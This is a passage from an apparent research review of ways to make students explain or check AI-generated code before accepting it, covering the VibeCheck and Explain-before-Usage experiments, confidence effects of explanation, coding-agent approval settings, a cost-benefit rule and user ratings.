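### Why Explain-before-Usage looked weaker

Explain-before-Usage is the most similar technique that Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested, but its result was less encouraging. The groups were so small that this could be due to chance, but several differences between the experiments might also explain it.

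The obvious difference is that Explain-before-Usage gives students the code even if they fail every question, while VibeCheck withholds it until they pass. This probably mattered less than it seems, because participants needed only 2.4 attempts on average to pass VibeCheck, so most encounters would have ended in about three tries under either rule. Still, knowing they had to pass to get the code might have made participants take the first attempt more seriously.

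The comparison groups also received different amounts of support, and a technique will look better against a group with less. Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave their baseline group a detailed explanation with the code, whereas Sankaranarayanan's unrestricted group had to ask for one, and most rarely did.

The difference in tests is perhaps the most likely reason. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had students write new programs from scratch, while Sankaranarayanan had participants repair a program they had just put together. Explaining code gives practice at reading it and working out why each part is there, which a programmer has to do to find a bug, but little practice at the planning needed to write a program from scratch. The questions in Explain-before-Usage also concerned a solution that students would not see again, while VibeCheck's questions covered the mechanism that participants later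 had to restore.

If this is right, blocking code until students explain it is better suited to courses that teach them to maintain and check AI-written programs than to courses that teach them to write programs unaided. A single experiment that tested the same students on both skills could settle this.

### One project in one sitting

Everyone in the VibeCheck experiment built the same application in a session of about two hours and began the repair task as soon as they finished building. The gate group may have remembered their explanations for half an hour without learning anything lasting. *Self Explanation Aids Acquisition Not Retention* (Ryan and Koppenhofer, 2022) reports an experiment with 199 college students in which explaining basic statistics concepts improved initial learning more than the students' usual study methods did, but this advantage was gone a semester later. Ryan and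 Koppenhofer suggest combining explanation with practice recalling the material at intervals. A programming course could do this by giving students a bug to fix in last month's project.

The participants also knew that researchers were monitoring them, which may have made them more patient with the gate than students working alone would be. Sankaranarayanan tried to reduce this effect by making the feedback look like ordinary editor warnings, but acknowledges that it may remain.

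Both AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, date from 2024, and newer assistants can write much more of an application per request. A learner using a newer assistant might meet the gate only once or twice, with hundreds of lines to explain each time, instead of six or seven times with a manageable piece. The gate would then need a way to divide the code into parts and select which ones to ask about. Sankaranarayanan has published the plugin, the programming task and the full procedure, so other researchers could repeat the experiment with a current model and add the groups the original lacked.

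## How does accepting generated code differ from accepting a recommendation?

A doctor ordering a drug, or someone accepting an AI's choice of ingredient, settles one or two questions they could have tried to answer alone. A student who accepts generated code may be accepting dozens of decisions, including some they could not have made, but they can run the program to see whether it works. These differences affect what a forcing step should require and when it should come.

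Suppose a student has a list of daily temperatures and wants a function, `moving_average`, that averages the temperatures over every run of a chosen number of consecutive days. With temperatures of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and runs of two days, the function should return 3, 5 and 7.

### A beginner may have no first answer to give

A physician can nearly always form some diagnosis before consulting software. A commit-first design depends on this diagnosis because, even if it is wrong, the physician can compare it with the advice. A student a few weeks into a course may not be able to write any version of `moving_average`. If the assistant refuses to help until the student has tried, the student may struggle for an hour or type a line of nonsense just to get help.

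The assistant could ask for something smaller:

- A plan in ordinary words, such as "average the first two days, then move along by one day and repeat".
- A test, meaning an input and the result it should give. Working out 3, 5 and 7 by hand takes arithmetic but no Python.
- A prediction of what the finished code will return for a particular list, made after reading the code but before running it.

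For a beginner, writing the test is probably the best place to start, because it requires only an understanding of the task and the assistant can later run the test on the generated code. Planning is closer to what the course is meant to teach, but a student who doesn't know how to begin will find planning almost as hard as writing the function.

The clinical model could still fit if the first answer doesn't have to be good. In the meal experiment, people working without AI usually got the answer wrong, yet answering first and the other forcing steps still helped people catch wrong advice. This is a strong argument for the model, although those participants chose from menus and so always had something to pick. An assistant could also give beginners options by asking, before it writes any code, whether the result for the four temperatures should be "3, 5, 7", "3, 5" or "3, 7".

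### One explanation covers only part of the code

Each recommendation in the meal experiment consisted of two choices. Even a short function contains more decisions than that. Suppose the assistant writes:

```python
def moving_average(values, size):
    averages = []
    for start in range(len(values) - size):
        window = values[start:start + size]
        averages.append(sum(window) / size)
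    return averages
```

This code reflects at least six decisions: whether the runs of days overlap, where the first one starts, where the loop stops, what to divide by, whether to round the results, and what to return if the list is shorter than the run. Some of these decisions depend on others. Dividing by `size` is right only if every run is complete, which depends on where the loop stops. If the loop continued to the end of the list, the last run would contain only the 8, and the function would return an average of 4 for it.

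A gate with a question about one line therefore tests only a sample of the code. If one of *n* decisions is wrong and the student answers questions about *k* of them, chosen at random, the chance that the wrong one is included is *k*/*n*. One question gives a 1 in 6 chance for a program with six decisions, while five questions give a 1 in 12 chance for a program with 60. Even when the wrong decision is included, the student has to notice the mistake. Professional reviewers have a similar problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a change that passes its tests and looks fine to a reviewer, with no record of whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

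Designers can improve on random questions by targeting places where mistakes are common, such as the ends of loops, or by asking how two parts of the code depend on each other. For example, to explain why dividing by `size` is always safe, a student has to look beyond the line that does the division.

A gate that asks about only part of the code is easier to defend as a way to teach than as a way to catch errors. Students who don't know which line the question will concern have a reason to read them all, just as they have a reason to study a whole course when the exam tests only a sample of it. Explaining one decision well may also teach them something even if they never examine the others. But a mistake that nobody asked about stays in the program.

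### Students can run the code

A student can run a function in a second to check it, but a physician can't treat the same patient twice to see which diagnosis was right. For the four temperatures, the function above returns 3 and 5. It leaves out the 7 because the loop stops one step too early, an off-by-one error. A test that compares the whole result with the one the student worked out by hand would reveal this immediately, without anyone having to explain the code.

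Tests are good at revealing crashes and wrong results on inputs that somebody thought to try. They can still miss several kinds of error:

- **Mistakes on untried inputs.** The faulty function passes a test with an empty list and a test that checks only the first average.
- **Mistakes copied into the test.** If the assistant writes the test by recording what its own function returns, the test will expect 3 and 5.
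- **Misunderstandings of the task.** If the student actually wanted separate two-day blocks, the right answer was 3 and 7, and a test expecting 3, 5 and 7 would approve the wrong program.
- **Faults that depend on timing or other systems.** The bug in the VibeCheck experiment would have gone unnoticed in any run where the server saved the course as it should.

An assistant for learners should therefore run tests before it asks for explanations. Students can then focus on what a passing test doesn't show, such as whether the function does what they wanted and whether they could write something like it.

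Doctors can run tests, as programmers can, but a scan helps only if someone thinks to order it. Many clinical forcing strategies are meant to get physicians to look further, such as the rule about searching for a second fracture. The equivalent for a student would be having to choose a test. *Do Not Copy/Paste* (Olatunji, Djire et al., 2026) lists a design of this kind, in which learners can't insert code until they have run or written tests, but does not evaluate it. This design is perhaps the closest match to the clinical idea, and it should catch more errors than asking for an explanation. But a student can run a good test on a function without learning how the function works.

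### Explaining why code works can make it seem right

Clinical forcing strategies usually prompt clinicians to consider what else could be wrong with a patient. Students who are asked to explain code instead give reasons why it works, which may make them more confident in the code whether or not it is correct.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and concludes that doing so made them more confident it was true. In one of the earliest such experiments, described in *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), people read psychiatric patients' case histories and wrote explanations of why a patient might later have done something, such as contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it still made them think it more likely. In another experiment,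 people who had explained a theory about social behaviour were still more confident in it a week later.

Koehler argues that people explain a claim by temporarily assuming it is true and seeing how well it accounts for the evidence. While they do this, they search for evidence and interpret it in ways that favour the claim over other possibilities.

*Does the process of explaining affect one's beliefs?* (Handley-Miner and Young, 2024) found the same effect with factual claims in three studies of 476 people. In the first study, participants read 30 science headlines and, for each one, tried to explain the finding, wrote down any thoughts about it, or retyped it word for word. Across the three studies, people thought a claim was more likely to be true after trying to explain it than in any of the comparison conditions. Writing down thoughts didn't have the same effect, so the extra attention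 involved in writing probably isn't the whole cause.

None of these experiments used code, but it is easy to see how the effect could arise. A student asked to explain the loop in `moving_average` might write:

> The loop stops at the length of the list minus the window size, so the window never runs past the end. Each time round, it takes the next few values, adds them up and divides by how many there are.

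The student's explanation is all true. It also connects cause and effect, which was enough to pass VibeCheck. But because the student has found a good reason for the subtraction, they may now be less likely to wonder whether the loop stops too soon.

A better-supported remedy is to have people consider the opposite of what they believe. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments that prompted this, either with direct instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A message telling students to check code carefully resembles that weaker instruction.

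The technique has worked on other kinds of judgement too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less influenced by a number they had been given if they first listed arguments against it. Hirt and Markman credit the technique with reducing overconfidence, citing work by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980). Koriat and colleagues describe earlier research on overconfidence in which answers that people gave with absolute certainty were wrong about 20% of the time.

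A function has no obvious opposite, but Hirt and Markman's experiments suggest that an alternative can help without being an opposite. They asked people to explain either one possible outcome of an event or two. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, apparently because it led people to think of further alternatives. The effect also depended on how plausible people found the alternative, so a far-fetched one may not help.

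For `moving_average`, the assistant could ask either of these questions:

- "Suppose this function sometimes leaves out a result. What is the shortest list that would show it?"
- "Another version of this function has `range(len(values) - size + 1)`. What would it return that this one doesn't?"

To answer the question about the shortest list, the student might try a list of two temperatures and a window of two days. The function should return one average, but the list's length minus the window size is zero, so the loop never runs and the function returns an empty list. The question about the other version leads the student to the same discovery by giving them a plausible alternative to explain.

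Questions like these can mislead students when the code is correct, as it usually will be on an introductory course. If explaining why something is true makes people believe it, explaining why a function is wrong could make a student distrust a correct one. The assistant should therefore let the student run the code on the suspected input straight away, which shows whether it handles that input correctly.

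Someone who favours plain explanations could cite *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), which seems to find the reverse. People rated how well they understood six things, such as how a zipper works, and then tried to explain one of them. Afterwards, they lowered their rating for the one they had tried to explain and, in all three experiments, for things they hadn't explained.

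The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of confidence. After explaining a loop, a student could be less sure that they understand loops but more sure that this one is correct. The loss of confidence may help the student learn by prompting questions, but it won't necessarily reveal a mistake in the loop.

A gate could also combine the two kinds of question. For example, if VibeCheck's pass mark were 4 instead of 3, students would have to consider both why the code works and what might go wrong.

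### The loss is the student's own, and it comes later

When a doctor makes a bad decision, a patient suffers, and colleagues may see the mistake in the record. A student who accepts correct code without understanding it will often get full marks for the exercise, and others may never notice the gap in understanding. The student struggles weeks later, in an exam or at work, and may not connect the difficulty with a function they accepted at the start of the course.

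In the clinical trials, written reasons changed prescribing only when colleagues could read them. If only a language model reads a student's explanations, the student has no reputation to protect. A course could provide human readers, for example by having teaching assistants discuss a few explanations with each student, or by requiring partners on a joint project to work from each other's explanations. The course could also set a short exercise without AI in the same week, so that students soon find out what they can't do.

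Who bears the loss also affects who can reasonably impose the step. A hospital can justify inconveniencing doctors because it is protecting patients. A company that stops a paying adult from using code, purely for that adult's own good, is harder to defend. A course can justify the step more easily because its students have signed up to learn and employers rely on its grades.

Defenders of the clinical model can fairly reply that clinicians don't bear the loss either, and that those in the warfarin trials kept ordering dangerous drug combinations although a patient could have bled. High stakes evidently don't make people stop and think, which is why a forcing function might be needed. A student facing a small, distant loss would need one even more. This is a reason to have some forcing step, but it doesn't favour a private text box. A similar step made no detectable difference in the trial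 on warfarin and painkillers.

### An agent may leave nothing to accept

An explanation gate needs a moment when the student takes the code, such as pressing "accept" or pasting from a chat window. Olatunji and colleagues call this moment the handoff and tried to make it less automatic. Their assistant put invisible characters into its code, so the code looked normal but usually failed to run when pasted. In a pilot with 18 people, those who received the altered code reported copying less and editing more, and they needed more attempts to complete the tasks.

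Coding agents can remove this step. An agent edits files and runs commands by itself, often changing many files before it reports back. If its code contained invisible characters, the agent would probably run into the error and fix it before the student saw anything.

Agents used to stop for approval more often. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described an agent that, by default, needed approval before writing any file or running any command. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) reported that an agent in Microsoft's code editor stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 in another.

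Several companies have since cut back on these interruptions. In May, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, stopped offering new users a setting called "Ask Every Time". In August, OpenAI retired a policy that made its agent, Codex, ask before every command that changed something, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026). The table shows the standard settings in late 2026, as described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach.

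| Agent | Standard setting | What it does without asking | When it asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode | Actions that a second AI model judges safe | After repeated blocks, or where the user has set a rule |
| Codex, in VS Code | Default Permissions | Edits to project files and routine commands | Before using the internet or anything outside the project |
| Cursor | Auto-review | Commands that the user has approved in advance, that can run in a sandbox, or that an AI model clears | When the agent wants to go ahead despite a block |
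| GitHub Copilot, in VS Code | Manual permissions | Common read-only commands and anything the user has approved in advance | Before other actions |

Generated code may already be in place before the user presses a button to accept it. According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, Copilot's agent in VS Code saves its edits to disk before the user reviews them, so running the program uses the new code. Pressing "Keep" only clears the mark showing that an edit is awaiting review. With Claude or Codex in the same editor, users see a comparison of the old and new files but have no buttons to keep or undo each edit.

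The remaining approvals mainly protect the user's computer and data, and people aren't very good at deciding when to give them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it, while the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was justifying a change to its product. Still, the decline looks much like alert fatigue among clinicians. A student who had to explain every action an agent took would probably stop reading just as quickly.

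The agent's plan may be a better place for a forcing step. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a proposal, and it normally can't edit files until the user approves. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests for permission. This doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully, since most commands are routine and plans more often need changing. But a plan is short enough to read and covers the whole run. A course could have students outline their own plan before seeing the agent's, or say which part of the agent's plan is most likely to fail.

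Someone who thinks the clinical model still fits could say that acceptance just happens later, when a student submits the assignment or a professional adds the changes to a shared project. Olatunji and colleagues count that last step as a handoff too. Submission has some advantages as a place for a gate, because the course controls it and it happens rarely, so students are less likely to start ignoring the gate.

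By submission, however, the student has a finished program that may run to hundreds of lines, and any single explanation covers even less of it. A gate at that point would be more like an oral exam on completed work. It would lose the requirement in the VibeCheck experiment that people understand each piece before they could build on it.

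## For which programming tasks is a demand for explanation worth its cost?

A course can't have students explain everything an assistant writes, because the explaining would soon take longer than the exercises, so someone has to choose which tasks should require an explanation. The experiments on generated code offer little guidance, since Sankaranarayanan's participants all built the same application and Kazemitabaar and colleagues used only algorithm exercises. In experiments outside programming, the task strongly affects whether people check an AI's answer at all, which suggests that the choice matters.

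### When people bother to check

Helena Vasconcelos and others argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they would gain, and accept the answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so people could spot the mistake without solving the maze themselves.

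| What the researchers changed | What happened to overreliance |
|---|---|
| Used a 25×25 maze instead of a 10×10 one, with no route shown | It rose |
| Highlighted the AI's route | It fell in 50×50 mazes, with no clear change in smaller ones |
| Wrote the route out ("left, left, up") instead of highlighting it | It rose to about the level with no explanation |
| Turned the route blue after it crossed a wall | It fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version |
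| Paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze | It fell |

In the last study, people could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or accept fewer credits to also see the highlighted route. They would give up about 17 more credits for the route in a 25×25 maze than in a 10×10 one, which suggests they have some sense of when help with checking is worth paying for.

The AI provided the explanations in these studies, so the results don't show what happens when people have to write their own. They show that the format of an explanation can determine whether people use it. Like the highlighted route, a failed test or a display of changing variables makes a mistake easy for a programmer to see. A long paragraph about the code is more like the written directions.

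The researchers suggest that forcing functions work by making it take more effort to rely on the AI. An explanation gate would do this too, since a student could no longer accept code with one click, but it wouldn't make the code any easier to check. The researchers also say they don't know how far their findings apply to open-ended work, where there may be no single correct answer.

Two experiments published in 2025, with 264 and 210 participants, tested partial explanations, which leave out some of the AI's reasoning so that people have to fill in the rest. De Jong, who led the research, reports in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) that people made the effort when they felt able to reason without the AI and otherwise relied on its suggestions.

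This can be reconciled with the maze studies, where explanations helped most on the hardest task, because the highlighted route reduced people's work, while a partial explanation added to it. Extra work seems to help only when people feel they can manage it. A student new to recursion might therefore follow the AI if asked to explain a whole function, but be willing to work out what the function returns for one small number.

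### Different questions about the same plan

The type of question matters as well as its difficulty. Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 participants to review AI-written plans and drafts, and planted errors in three of the five writing tasks. The plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step, the one for reorganising meeting minutes lacked a necessary step, and the one for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. Each error carried over into the draft.

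People in the assumptions group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed to include it. They could pick from a menu or write their own answer. People in the "what if" group chose the step they thought most important and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. Others answered both kinds of question or neither.

The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the "what if" group most often. This was the only statistically significant difference in overreliance between groups (p = .008). The experiment gives some reason to prefer questions about assumptions to "what if" questions, but the main comparison doesn't establish that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. Asking both kinds of question brought no clear advantage, perhaps because it divided people's attention.

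Participants' opinions poorly predicted these results. They rated the combination of both kinds of question as most helpful. According to the abstract, they also found "what if" questions more helpful than questions about assumptions, but that difference wasn't significant.

An appendix complicates the main finding. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it gives these rates of accurate judgement, meaning that people correctly recognised whether the AI's work contained an error:

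| Questions asked | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% |
| Both kinds | 42% |
| None | 52% |
| "What if" | 58% |

This order is the reverse of the one in the unadjusted results, where the assumptions group was the most accurate. The results by task are also reversed, with people judging faulty work more accurately than sound work in the adjusted figures but less accurately in the unadjusted ones.

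One plausible explanation is that the adjusted analysis accidentally counted wrong judgements instead of right ones. If so, the assumptions group made fewer wrong judgements than people who were asked nothing (33% vs. 52%, p = .002), and the evidence for these questions is stronger than in the main results. If the appendix is correct as printed, the questions made people's judgement worse. Someone with the data could quickly check which is true.

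Ghosh and colleagues think questions about assumptions suit plans because every step rests on some assumption, and people can examine that assumption without imagining a chain of consequences. They expect the same questions to help programmers notice early that an AI has misunderstood what they want. Suppose a student asks for a game that keeps high scores, and the AI plans to store them in the player's web browser. The plan rests on the assumption that each player will always use the same device. A student who noticed this could change the plan before the AI wrote any code.

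"What if" questions may work better for code than they did for writing, because a student can change a line of code and run it, while the participants had to imagine how a different plan would turn out. Ghosh and colleagues suggest saving these questions for later in a programming task, when the aim is to find unusual inputs or ways the program could fail. They haven't tested either suggestion on programmers.

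### Adding to code that someone else wrote

Professional programmers spend more than half their time understanding existing code, according to research cited by Qiao and colleagues. In their own experiment with GitHub Copilot, 15 graduate students worked on an unfamiliar sports-tracking web application of 3,818 lines.

Each student had 30 minutes to add a feature without Copilot, then 30 minutes to add another with it. One feature let users record a distance and the other let them attach a picture. The features were about equally difficult, and the researchers varied which one students added first. After each session, students had ten minutes to answer eight questions about the code.

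| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the first part of the feature | 21.4 min | 10.5 min |
| Automated tests passed, out of 13 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Comprehension score, out of 15 | 7.86 | 7.27 |

The improvements in speed and tests passed were large and statistically significant, but the small drop in comprehension could easily be due to chance (p = .59). With only 15 students, the study could have missed a real change of a point or two in either direction.

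The order of the sessions also makes the comprehension scores hard to interpret. Students had already spent half an hour with the application and answered one set of questions about it before they got Copilot. This should have raised their second score, so the lack of improvement might hide harm from using Copilot. But they may also have been tired by then.

Even if Copilot did not harm comprehension, the students added more working code without understanding the application any better. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but scored only 5 points on the questions. Qiao and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which developers changing another unfamiliar program understood it about equally well with and without AI.

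Some of the questions were about where to make a change, such as which files to edit to add a new error message. Others were about how the application would behave if a particular block of code were removed. Students whose test results improved most with Copilot tended to do worse on the removal questions (a correlation of −.57) and better on the questions about where to make changes (.50), but neither correlation remained significant after the researchers corrected for having checked five kinds of question.

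These patterns are too uncertain to show that Copilot weakens one kind of understanding, but removal questions still seem useful to ask before a student accepts a change. An assistant can often tell a student where to put new code, and tests can show whether the new feature works. But to predict what would break without a block of code, the student has to know what the rest of the program uses it for.

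Qiao and colleagues also compared the eight students who understood the code best with the other seven. While using Copilot, the top eight went from writing code back to reading it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They spent 8% of the session reading Copilot's responses, while the others spent 24%. Better programmers may already work this way, so the habit might not have caused their higher scores. If the habit did help, a written explanation might be less useful than a step that gets students to open the surrounding code.

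The researchers propose some steps of this kind but haven't tested them. An assistant could ask students which files they expect to change before it shows its solution, or remind them to look at a large change they have accepted without opening. These steps would take less time than writing an explanation.

The time worth spending on an explanation step also depends on how long the program will be in use. Qiao and colleagues cite a study of software projects in which adopting an AI coding tool increased speed for only two months, while the added complexity of the code persisted. Understanding a change is worth more in a program that someone will maintain for years than in an exercise that nobody will open again.

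### A rule for deciding

The rule below is a simple way to combine these considerations. It doesn't come from any of the studies, and nobody has tested it. A check is worthwhile when the errors it is expected to catch, plus the value of what the learner gains, exceed the cost of wrongly rejecting good code plus the time the check takes:

*p* × *c* × *M* + *L* > (1 − *p*) × *w* × *R* + *T*

- *p* is the chance that the code contains a mistake after the usual tests.
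- *c* is the chance that the check leads the learner to catch a mistake they would otherwise have missed.
- *M* is the cost of a mistake that nobody catches.
- *L* is the value of what the learner gains from the check, measured as later work saved.
- *w* is the chance that the check makes the learner reject correct code.
- *R* is the cost of rejecting correct code, such as the time spent replacing it.
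- *T* is the time the check takes.

*M*, *L*, *R* and *T* are all in minutes. The numbers in the examples are guesses, chosen to show how the rule works.

Suppose a student asks for a configuration file that tells a code formatter how long lines may be and which folders to skip. Say 2% of such files contain a mistake, explaining the file would catch one in five of those mistakes, and an uncaught mistake would waste 30 minutes. The student learns little that will be useful later, so *L* is 1. The explanation takes 4 minutes, and there is a 5% chance that the student rejects a good file and spends 10 minutes replacing it.

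- **Benefit:** 0.02 × 0.2 × 30 + 1 = 1.12 minutes
- **Cost:** 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 + 4 = 4.49 minutes

The check costs about four times what it is worth, so the student should just run the formatter and see whether it works.

Now suppose the student is meeting recursion for the first time. A recursive function calls itself to solve a smaller version of the same problem. This one adds up the whole numbers from *n* down to zero:

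```python
def total(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 0
    return n + total(n - 1)
```

The assistant could ask what `total(3)` returns and what makes the function stop calling itself. To answer, the student has to follow the calls from 3 down to 0, where the function returns 0, and then add the numbers to get 6.

Suppose the chance of a mistake is again 2%, answering the question would help the learner catch three mistakes in ten, and an uncaught mistake would waste 20 minutes. Answering takes 6 minutes, and the chance of rejecting good code and the time lost by doing so are the same as before. The course will keep using recursion, so suppose also that understanding it now saves 25 minutes later.

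- **Benefit:** 0.02 × 0.3 × 20 + 25 = 25.12 minutes
- **Cost:** 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 + 6 = 6.49 minutes

By these numbers, the question is well worth asking, and nearly all of the benefit comes from learning. It would still be worth asking if the learning saved only 7 minutes, but not if it saved 6.

That makes *L* the most important number in the example, and it is also the hardest to estimate. Neither the Kazemitabaar studies nor the VibeCheck experiment measured how much time anyone saved weeks later.

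*T* can also be too low if it includes only the minutes the check takes. Chen and colleagues found that people who practised more calculus problems learned about as much as people who explained fewer. If a student would otherwise use the six minutes for another exercise, they also lose what that exercise would have taught.

The rule applies to a particular piece of code, so tasks that look alike can get different answers. For example, a configuration file might control who can reach a database over the internet. If a mistake in it exposes the data and takes 50 hours to fix, *M* is 3,000 minutes. With the other numbers unchanged from the formatter example, the benefit of a check rises to 13 minutes, well above the 4.49 minutes it takes.

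Asking for an explanation also becomes less worthwhile with repetition. By the tenth recursion exercise, answering the same question might take longer than the minute or two of later work it saves. De Jong warns that people who keep seeing the same prompt may also learn to answer it without thinking. It would make sense to ask about a concept when it is new and again a few weeks later, rather than in every exercise.

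### When assistants make fewer mistakes

As assistants improve, the chance of a mistake (*p*) falls, so there are fewer mistakes to catch. The next table shows the net benefit of each check as *p* drops from 20% to 0.2%, with everything else unchanged.

| Code | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatter settings | −2.2 min | −3.4 min | −3.5 min |
| Database access settings | +117 min | +8.5 min | −2.3 min |
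| First recursion exercise | +19.8 min | +18.6 min | +18.5 min |

As mistakes become rarer, the check on database access goes from very valuable to not worth the time once fewer than about one file in 170 contains a mistake, even though each mistake is still as damaging. The recursion question keeps nearly all its value, because the student has as much to learn from correct code as from faulty code.

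Error-catching might decline even faster than these figures suggest. People tend to rely more on an AI that is usually right, so they may become less likely to notice its rare mistakes, in which case *c* would fall along with *p*. For settings that could expose private data, an automatic check is probably a better long-term safeguard than asking a student a question.

The value of learning a skill doesn't depend directly on how often the assistant is wrong, but it could change for other reasons. If programmers never have to write a formatter's settings by hand, there is little point in learning how. But an assistant that writes whole applications may make it more important to understand how their parts fit together. A teacher using the rule would therefore have to decide which skills students will need in a few years.

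### Matching the question to the task

It is usually best not to ask students to explain routine syntax, such as opening a file or formatting a date, because they can run the code and look up the details when they need them. When the code introduces a new concept, it is worth asking about one small case, which most beginners can attempt.

Debugging deserves more attention than its share of a course might suggest, because the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind on it. Before the assistant offers a fix, a student could say what they expected the program to do, what it did instead and where the two first differ. These details also give the assistant better information.

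No one has tested all of these pairings in one experiment. The evidence for each is partial at best, and some of it comes from tasks other than programming.

| Task | Question worth asking | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| New concept | "What does this return for a small input, and why?" | **Partly.** Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested similar questions on algorithm exercises and found no clear gain. |
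| Routine syntax | None. Run the code. | **No.** |
| Debugging | "Where does the program first do something you didn't expect?" | **No.** The VibeCheck gate improved later repairs, but its questions came while people were building the program. |
| Unfamiliar codebase | "What would stop working if we removed this block?" | **No.** Qiao and colleagues used such questions to measure understanding, not to improve it. |
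| Design choice | "What does this plan assume about the users or the data?" | **Only for writing.** Ghosh and colleagues found fewer errors accepted than with "what if" questions, but no clear gain over asking nothing. |

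## What can be done about users rating such tools lower?

An assistant's questions, however well chosen, can't teach a student who has stopped using it. The ratings in the meal experiment show only a small penalty for forcing steps, and it came mostly from people who enjoy thinking hard, though Kazemitabaar and colleagues, like many others, cite the experiment as evidence that people dislike such steps. But the participants couldn't switch to another AI, as a student can in a few seconds.

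### How large is the penalty?

After each block of meals, participants rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | No AI | Explanations alone | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would like to use this system frequently." | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement." | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I found this task difficult." | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
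| "The system was complex." | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing lowered people's willingness to use the system by 0.16 points and their trust in it by 0.19, but neither difference was statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true loss of willingness could be anything from zero to about 0.4 points. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, though no more difficult, and much preferred them to having no AI.

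Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, concluding that people did best with the designs they liked least. They base this largely on a separate analysis of correlations. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse, while those who found the task harder were better at spotting the right ingredient.

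The correlations have other possible explanations. Some people may be more trusting of any AI and so follow more of its bad advice, whichever design they use. Noticing the AI's mistakes could also lower someone's opinion of it. In that case, a slightly lower trust rating would partly reflect that the forcing step had worked, and a designer who restored the trust might also bring back the overreliance.

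### Who gained and who objected

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing steps might mainly help people who already like to think things through. They therefore used four questions to measure participants' need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and divided the participants at the median score.

| | High scorers, explanations alone | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, explanations alone | Low scorers, forcing |
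|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Got the whole answer right when the AI was wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Would like to use the system frequently (out of 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| Trusted the AI (out of 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

High scorers liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than explanations alone, while low scorers' ratings didn't fall at all. The paper concludes that forcing benefited high scorers more, because only they got significantly more whole answers right. But low scorers improved almost as much at finding the ingredient, which is the fairer test. The paper analysed each group separately and didn't report whether their gains differed. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that chance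 could explain the difference on either measure.

The table also shows that, with explanations alone, low scorers followed the wrong advice less often than high scorers (50% vs. 77%), which casts doubt on the idea that people who dislike effort are the ones who copy an AI's mistakes. Low scorers made more mistakes of their own instead, perhaps because they paid less attention to both the advice and the meal. Students like this need help with the task as well as a reason to slow down, so a gate that only rejects poor explanations might do little for them.

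People low in need for cognition don't always benefit from forcing. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among those low in need for cognition. So the learners who might most need a forcing step may tolerate it well, but it's uncertain how much they would gain.

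### What learners complained about

We can't tell from the ratings in the meal experiment what people disliked, but students in the two studies by Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave more specific comments. Some who used Explain-before-Usage, the technique most like an explanation gate, said it asked about lines whose purpose was obvious, or helped them understand "just little bits" of the code. One wanted more personal feedback than a display of the correct answer. Others said the feedback had shown them where their reasoning went wrong.

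Students complained about the number of steps in Trace-and-Predict and the lack of a "skip button", even for straightforward sections. In the second study, 15 of the 42 participants were reluctant to use the revised version, mainly because it took so long. Seven found its questions too simple or repetitive, and six said it disrupted their work. The technique also had the highest average on the unassisted test, although its lead could have been due to chance.

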